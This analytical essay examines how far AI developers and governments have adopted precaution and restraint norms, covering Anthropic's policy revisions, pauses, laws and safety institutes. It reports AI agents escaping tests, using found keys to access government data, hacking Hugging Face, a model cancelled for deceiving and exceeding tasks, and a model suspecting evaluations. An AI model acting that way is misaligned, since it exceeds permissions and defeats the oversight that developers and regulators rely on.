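For the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts graded the practices of eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI did best with a C+, and no company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, which is a reason for some caution about its choice of criteria.

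In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, and published a safety report only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the promise it had made in Seoul. Google said the early version was experimental. That response passes the excuse test, because Google defended its conduct without rejecting the promise, but a company can keep calling its models experimental while millions of people use them.

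### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required the company to have stricter safeguards ready if a model passed a certain level of ability, for example in biology. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause development and deployment. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did, so it was the closest any leading developer had come to adopting the restraint norm for itself.

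The promise lasted until 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a longer laboratory trial did not clearly show that the risk was high. Second, governments had become less interested in safety. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a research institute, had judged that protecting a model's weights against the most capable governments was "currently not possible".

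An executive told the magazine TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still contains promises to delay some models, but they depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of the company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk, and its own precautions are weaker than theirs.

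Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. People who worry about AI usually describe this situation, and Anthropic considers it likely enough to prepare for. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision open. This position is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which Anthropic had also signed and which made no exception for careless rivals.

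Opinions differ on whether Anthropic broke its word. Holden Karnofsky, who works there, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that earlier versions had warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. The earlier versions did contain the warning Karnofsky describes, but a promise that its author may withdraw when it becomes inconvenient gives other people little to rely on. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a firmer commitment.

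Rhetorical entrapment failed here because Anthropic could change its stated policy, whereas European governments could not easily claim that their union had never been open to all democracies. But Anthropic did not decouple its policy from its practice. It writes that it could have kept the old policy and defined the future safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but that it rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. Retreating openly is more honest than doing so secretly, and it lets critics see what has changed.

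The pause was only one of many changes. The changelog in Anthropic's policy shows that most revisions made some rules stricter and others looser.

| Revision | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Up to six months between full assessments instead of three |
| March 2025 | New threshold for AI that could help state weapons programmes | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
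| May 2025 | None | Security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases | No unconditional promise to pause |
| April 2026 | The company's oversight trust may request outside reviews | None |
| July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a report | Fewer staff must see the unredacted report |

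The stricter rules are mostly about measuring and reporting danger, which is the precaution norm, while the largest concession is on restraint.

Anthropic's main rivals had made similar exceptions a year earlier. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own safety measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That April, in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had increased and would announce the change publicly. Coggins and colleagues (2025) argue that the framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices.

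All three leading developers therefore endorse restraint only if their rivals practise it too. A company could mean this sincerely, since stopping alone might achieve nothing. But each can also cite the others as its reason not to stop, so the condition may never be met.

### Pauses and cancelled products

OpenAI has paused training more often than its written policy might suggest. According to Axios, Sam Altman said the company had to pause training because of the July 2026 incident, when its agents escaped from a test. It paused again on 25 September, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites that summer. Some had found developer keys and used them to collect data from the Department of Education, which turned out to be public.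 Others had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked to.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra three days later. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model was more prone than earlier ones to deceive and to go beyond its task. He gives OpenAI credit for cancelling it, but thinks a private company shouldn't be the one deciding.

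These acts set OpenAI back, though perhaps only modestly. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before, a pace that Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, calls "breakneck". Customers had a new model to use while they waited about a month longer for the next one, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

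Product quality explains the cancellation about as well as the precaution norm does. OpenAI was selling Astra as a system that could work without supervision, and few businesses want an assistant that lies and exceeds its instructions. Liability and reputation probably also contributed, because OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems and a second break-in would have been much harder to excuse. The training pauses are somewhat better evidence for the norm. A model in training has no customers, so OpenAI could have continued and fixed the problem before release. But both pauses came when lawmakers and journalists were watching closely.

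A norm explains more of a developer's restraint when customers would pay for the dangerous ability. In April 2026, Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, so that they could repair their software first. Two months later, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

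The precaution norm requires this kind of restriction, and it cost Anthropic about two months of general sales. But Anthropic may have had other motives. The restriction was good advertising, and if criminals had used the model to attack hospitals, Anthropic might have faced lawsuits and a much more hostile government.

The Chinese company Moonshot made a different kind of sacrifice by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one was still far better at hacking than anything the company had offered before.

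Moonshot published the model's weights in November, which may explain its choice of method. Once the weights are public, a developer can no longer monitor users or block requests, so it can only change what the model knows beforehand. Moonshot also had a commercial reason to be careful, since a crime committed with its model would have strengthened the case for an American ban on Chinese open models. But if it acted partly because developers are now expected to limit such abilities, the precaution norm has spread beyond the circle of Californian companies whose staff know one another and read the same forums.

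### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the training of its next model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that initial training moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in general releases. That would be a different sacrifice, because a company that delays training can still sell everything it has already built.

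Anthropic also took staff off other work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

In one respect this is the best evidence so far that a developer will hold back even when doing so hurts its own interests. Anthropic delayed although no accident had prompted it, no law required it, and its own policy did not require a delay while rivals kept going. Amodei argues that six weeks is substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

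Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% that day, though some of the rise may have been due to rumours over the weekend of a breakthrough in breaking encryption. If investors reward a reputation for caution, the delay may have paid for itself. An analysis published by Fudan University argues that Anthropic has long built a story about safety that strengthens its market position. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa was sceptical of the company's call in June for a way to pause AI worldwide. He told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that he thought Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead".

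The share price is weak evidence about motive, because Amodei had to decide before he knew how investors would react. But it makes the cost test harder to apply to Anthropic than to other companies. Customers and recruits choose Anthropic partly for its caution, so it can gain from actions that would only hurt a rival that took them.

Entrapment may also have contributed. In September Amodei had published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and critics could reasonably ask why his own company had not. A few days before the stock market launch, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the launch, more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters, and Jacob Coxon spoke to them. Nolan reports that Amodei then proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much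 more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a voluntary 14-day version. Entrapment predicts a concession, but this one is much smaller than the demand.

### What the companies have not given up

None of these acts stopped the race. In November METR, whose researchers had seen Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic delayed only one stage of one model. If METR's estimate is right, even a six-week halt to all progress would still leave 46 weeks of work in the year, enough for about as much improvement as 92 weeks at the old speed.

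METR's estimate is also close to a threshold that Anthropic set itself. Under Anthropic's policy, AI research counts as automated if progress doubles and AI plausibly accounts for much of the increase. METR's researchers believe AI is a large part of the reason for the faster pace. The two measures differ, because the policy concerns overall ability and compares it with a period before AI contributed much to research. In July Anthropic also specified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly accelerated research but other factors slowed it by as much. The company may therefore be right that it has not crossed the threshold, but it makes that judgment itself.

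In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

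OpenAI more clearly broke a costly promise. In July 2023 it announced that it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superhuman AI, although developers compete for computing power and OpenAI's products needed it too. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share.

By contrast, companies tend to keep promises that also help their business. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding ways round its own safeguards, almost three months early. The system is useful, but any company selling AI to businesses would want one. Anthropic's plan for matching the speed of its research to its safeguards will be more informative. It is due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic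 Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### When nobody is watching

Outsiders know least about how companies behave in private. In a talk for CFR's *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said that Anthropic delayed its first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was not sure the technology was safe. Hardly anyone outside Anthropic was paying attention then, and the company was new and badly needed a product. Amodei's account reflects well on him, but it is not in dispute that Anthropic let OpenAI reach the public first with ChatGPT.

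The incidents of 2026 are mixed evidence. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had misbehaved on federal websites, but only months after some of the events. Transluce, an outside evaluator, reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had also tried to hack into a Department of Education site. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon's report appeared.

Employees are the people most likely to notice if a company's practice differs from its policy, provided they know enough about its work. Staff at Biopreparat sometimes did not. Anthropic used to have to show its unredacted risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now has to show them to at least 200 employees, and 200 is under 4% of the company by the LinkedIn count from July. The rest see a version with few redactions. Anthropic has also promised not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns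 in public, and has agreed to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. If the evaluators can publish what they find, there will be much less unobserved conduct at the company to test.

Nobody can yet say whether these habits would survive new leaders, because Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have run their companies or laboratories almost from the start. OpenAI came closest to a change of leader in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and then took him back within days. Most of the directors who had removed him left, and over the following months the company did not keep its promise of computing power. Its safety framework, published weeks after his return, has lasted. It is too early to judge the effect of Anthropic's change of owners, because the new shareholders have so far seen only one costly decision, and they made money on it.

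The absence of debate is easiest to find in testing. Staff at the leading companies argue about which tests to run and what the results mean, but apparently no longer about whether to test a new frontier model for its ability to help with biological weapons. These companies seem to have internalized part of the precaution norm. They are nowhere near internalizing restraint, since their heads argue about it in public essays.

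### Could the standards be eroding?

Silence about a standard can also mean that people have become used to a lower one. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) develops this possibility. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Each time a shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. By the night before *Challenger*'s final launch, the burden of proof had shifted to the engineers who wanted to wait, who had to show that flying was unsafe.

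This account does not assume that anyone was dishonest. The managers sincerely believed that the shuttle would fly, and they followed their procedures. Normalized deviance differs in this way from decoupling, in which practice departs from the rules, because people can obey every rule while the meaning of "safe" changes without their noticing.

Barkett and colleagues find four causes of such drift in the *Challenger* disaster, the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Organizations are under pressure to produce, people take past success as proof of safety, information about danger stays in one part of the organization, and regulators lose their independence. Boeing's own employees, for example, did much of the safety certification that the American aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. Frontier AI developers are in a similar position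 when they write their own safety frameworks, run the tests and decide whether they have passed.

On this reading, safety frameworks are less reassuring than they seem, because a company could complete every step in one and still drift towards disaster. The paper also casts doubt on some of the good signs, such as OpenAI's statement in September that it expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged. That may be prudent, but it may also be how companies come to treat an escape from a test as routine.

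Barkett and colleagues acknowledge most of their argument's limits. They describe their contribution as conceptual, call for empirical tests, and accept that resignations and loosened policies are equally consistent with drift and with companies learning under difficult conditions. Their three cases are all disasters, so the cases can't show how many organizations faced the same pressures and avoided one. AI companies also talk about these dangers far more than NASA or Boeing did. And drift grows when nothing visibly fails, but when something visibly went wrong in July 2026, OpenAI stopped training instead of treating the problem as acceptable.

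They propose telling the two readings apart by looking at when and how companies revise their policies. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new information about safety. If deviance is becoming normal, revisions should follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and exceptions for competition should become more entrenched.

Anthropic's changelog gives some support to both explanations, learning from experience and drift. The company said it replaced three-month assessments because they had forced staff to rush through tests instead of improving them. In May 2025, the same month it first had to meet its security standard, it dropped the standard's requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders. Its reasoning was plausible, since the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users and not from a few dishonest employees, but the timing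 is what one would expect from drift. The February 2026 rewrite fits both explanations, because Anthropic gave ambiguous test results and competition as reasons for the same change. One company's revisions are too few to show which explanation is right, and researchers would have to decide what counts as permissive before reading them.

Anthropic's delayed training run is a clearer comparison. Amodei has said the run will start in January only if the company is satisfied with its progress on safety. A rival may well release a better model before then, in which case Anthropic would have to decide whether to keep waiting.

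## Has the concern become law and routine in government?

If Anthropic decides in January to stop waiting, it will break only its own promise, and it has rewritten its safety policy before. A law gives a company less control over such decisions. Finnemore and Sikkink expect law, bureaucracies and professional training to bring a norm to its last stage, internalization.

### What the laws require

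The European Union has the strictest rules. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must test for the "systemic risks" their models may pose, reduce them and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among those risks, along with cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear incidents.

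These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then its AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models and order changes. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can also fine a developer up to €15 million or, if higher, 3% of worldwide turnover.

Congress has passed no comparable law, so American states have written their own. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars of damage, and lists a model evading its developer's control among the causes. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes a similar New York law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and Morrison Foerster's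 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

China's binding rules on generative AI mostly concern illegal or politically unwelcome content. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee revised in September 2025, discusses loss of control, but it is guidance, with no penalty for ignoring it.

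| Law or document | Main duty for developers | Penalty | Start | Norm served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal of the model | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | Acknowledgement, precaution |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 | Acknowledgement, precaution |
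| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation | January 2027 | Acknowledgement, precaution |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Civil penalties | January 2027 | Precaution |
| China's generative AI measures | Assess and register many public services | Warnings, suspension of the service | August 2023 | Precaution, mostly about content |
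| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | None (guidance) | None | September 2025 | Acknowledgement |

California's law makes a voluntary promise partly binding, because the state can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. But the developer writes the framework and may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A rule like this would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. The fines are also small. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the largest fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

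None of these laws requires restraint, though the Commission's power over models already on sale comes closest. When a journalist asked about OpenAI's escaped agents in September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Even a recall would only take the model off the European market. The company could still run it on its own computers in California and use it to build the next one.

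The EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps developers show that they comply with the Act, goes a little further. Companies that accept its safety chapter promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, though each company sets its own standard for what is acceptable.

California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then signed the milder SB 53 a year later. One state's experience is weak evidence, but it fits the expectation that precaution can become law more easily than restraint.

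### Brussels tries out its powers

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face days before the Commission gained its new powers. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the break-in from a company blog post.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their extra duties. He had found the office very cooperative until then. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Constantin (2026)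 writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient.

The investigation may fail because the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and the lawyers Constantin cites say this exemption covers the companies' tests. If they are right, Europe's rules on loss of control don't apply to the stage of development at which the clearest examples have occurred. California's law covers that stage slightly better, because it requires large developers to give the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

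The AI Office is also small for the job. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, counts 34 people in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 16,000 employees listed on LinkedIn in July 2026. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

With so few staff, the office has to rely heavily on what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents had happened and what the companies had changed since. The newsletter, which the Future of Life Institute publishes, also summarizes an open letter from three civil society groups. The groups point out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations,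 and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example on how much computing power a company used.

That is a serious weakness, similar to that of the biological weapons convention, whose members mostly had to take one another's word. But the AI Office, unlike the convention's members, can request access to a model and fine a company that breaks the rules. The Commission adopted detailed procedures for evaluating models on 20 July, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). As far as is known, the office has so far enforced the rules only by asking questions. Using its stronger powers would probably provoke the US government, because Donald Trump has already accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it fined Google under a different law.

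### Overriding and postponing the rules

American states' AI laws may not last. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. EPIC, a privacy group, has since contested every federal attempt to pre-empt (override) them, and argues that no president or agency can erase a state's AI law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

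Congress has more power to do so. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. But it would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

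Not all supporters of pre-emption therefore reject precaution. Two audits a year would be stricter than Illinois's single audit, and some of the dispute is about which government should regulate developers. Campaigners have more to fear from a bill that overrides the states without requiring audits. Such a bill looks less likely to pass now that Democrats have won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, but House Democrats also rejected the June draft within hours of its release.

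The EU has postponed some of its AI rules, mostly ones that don't concern catastrophe. It moved the rules on "high-risk" uses, such as software for hiring or lending, to December 2027, and those on AI built into regulated products to August 2028, according to the European Commission. Enforcement for the most capable models began on schedule. Gao adds that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for supervising the market. National authorities will do much of the work on high-risk systems, so this delay is also a bigger setback for people concerned about biased hiring software than for those concerned about superintelligence.

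### Two institutes and five names

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. Both countries have since changed government, and neither institute still has "safety" in its name.

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, seven months after Labour replaced the Conservatives. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. The change therefore removed subjects that matter more to AI ethics researchers than to people worried about extinction.

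The institute still studies loss of control. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it describes tests of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which makes any good behaviour in the tests less reassuring. The institute had pre-release access to Mythos 5.2 but not to Mythos 5.1.

The American institute has fared worse. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025). Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. But MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*,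 saw the institute's core mission continuing.

MacKenzie was largely right about the testing. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers could see what a model was able to do. That month Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that built on earlier partnerships. The centre has also continued the joint tests with the British institute that began under Joe Biden.

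Carvao was closer to the truth about accountability. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. One director lost the job within days in April. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next director, Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST has been doing both jobs since.

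The charge that the centre stopped publishing needs some qualification. NIST lists several recent documents, including an August item on a Chinese model, draft guidance on testing, and advice on handling incidents while training and evaluating AI. Some of these may have appeared after the ABC News story. But every model named on the list since the centre was renamed in 2025 is Chinese. A public assessment of a rival's model informs buyers, but it puts no pressure on the American companies that build the most capable systems.

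The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost identical to the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Under both versions, staff are to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of control is in neither list, although both include checking adversaries' systems for covert, malicious behaviour. The incident guidance suggests that staff are working on a form of loss of control anyway, since the summer's escapes happened during tests.

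DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that in October the department also ordered its staff to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", in emails, speeches and job titles. Officials who may never have thought about losing control of AI must now use a word that campaigners used as a warning. A routine shows internalization only if the people who follow it have also absorbed the reason for it.

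Who controls the centre may matter more than its name. According to two former officials cited by ABC News, staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) says the administration also planned to move three senior officials to the White House, under the national cyber director and Michael Kratsios, the science adviser who had rejected a pause at the UN. Some people quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could alter or suppress inconvenient findings, while others think the centre could gain influence and money.

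In June a House committee approved a bill by Obernolte that would write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until a bill like that passes, a commerce secretary can redesign the centre by announcement, as Lutnick did. The centre's testing has continued through two name changes and the arrival of a hostile government, which is better evidence that the concern has become routine than most government statements about AI. But companies still take part voluntarily, and in September Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" without explaining how anyone would monitor it.

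### Who learns to do this work?

Professional training is the weakest of the three carriers of the norm. Doctors must take compulsory courses and can lose their licence, but anyone an AI company hires may train a frontier model. Universities have started to teach AI safety, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published a textbook for such courses in 2024, but students can still finish a machine learning degree without taking a safety course. Much specialist training happens in programmes such as MATS, which mostly attract people who already care about the problem.

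Conferences have gone a little further. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the wider effects of their work, and later made the subject part of a checklist. An author can satisfy this requirement with a sentence about bias or energy use, so it does little to make catastrophic risk an ordinary professional concern.

Engineering standards are at an early stage. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft voluntary guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra help that an AI system gives to someone attempting a task. Evaluators measure uplift to judge whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. If laboratories and auditors adopt a common method, new employees could learn it as part of the job, much as structural engineers learn to calculate loads.

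Government purchasing could make AI testing routine among people who have no interest in AI safety. The American centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support evaluations of AI systems before the government buys them. But an agency that tests a chatbot before buying it may only want one that works and doesn't leak documents, so this is at best indirect evidence that concern about catastrophic risk has become routine.

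Lawyers may be internalizing the precaution norm faster than engineers. Mätzler's advice on the AI Office's questions appeared on the website of the IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals. The IAPP has more than 160 local chapters and sells training and certificates. Its members can make a career of knowing what the AI Act requires without believing that AI could kill everyone.

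These laws can matter even while they are contested. Internalization by repetition, as among the officials who ran the ozone treaty, can begin while politicians are still arguing. OpenAI and Anthropic have to answer the Commission's questions even if their lawyers dispute its right to ask. Somebody at each company must keep a record of incidents and explain it to an official, who will ask again next year. If a court later narrows the law or Congress overrides it, staff may keep recording incidents because they are used to it and find it useful.

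The reply has limits, since the same procedures can also lead to decoupling, in which the paperwork is in order but the engineering doesn't change. Habits also take time to form, and the American centre has struggled to keep staff long enough. Most importantly, people get used to what they actually do, and developers and officials are getting practice in testing and reporting but almost none in stopping. When the American government effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026, it did not use any of the laws in the table.
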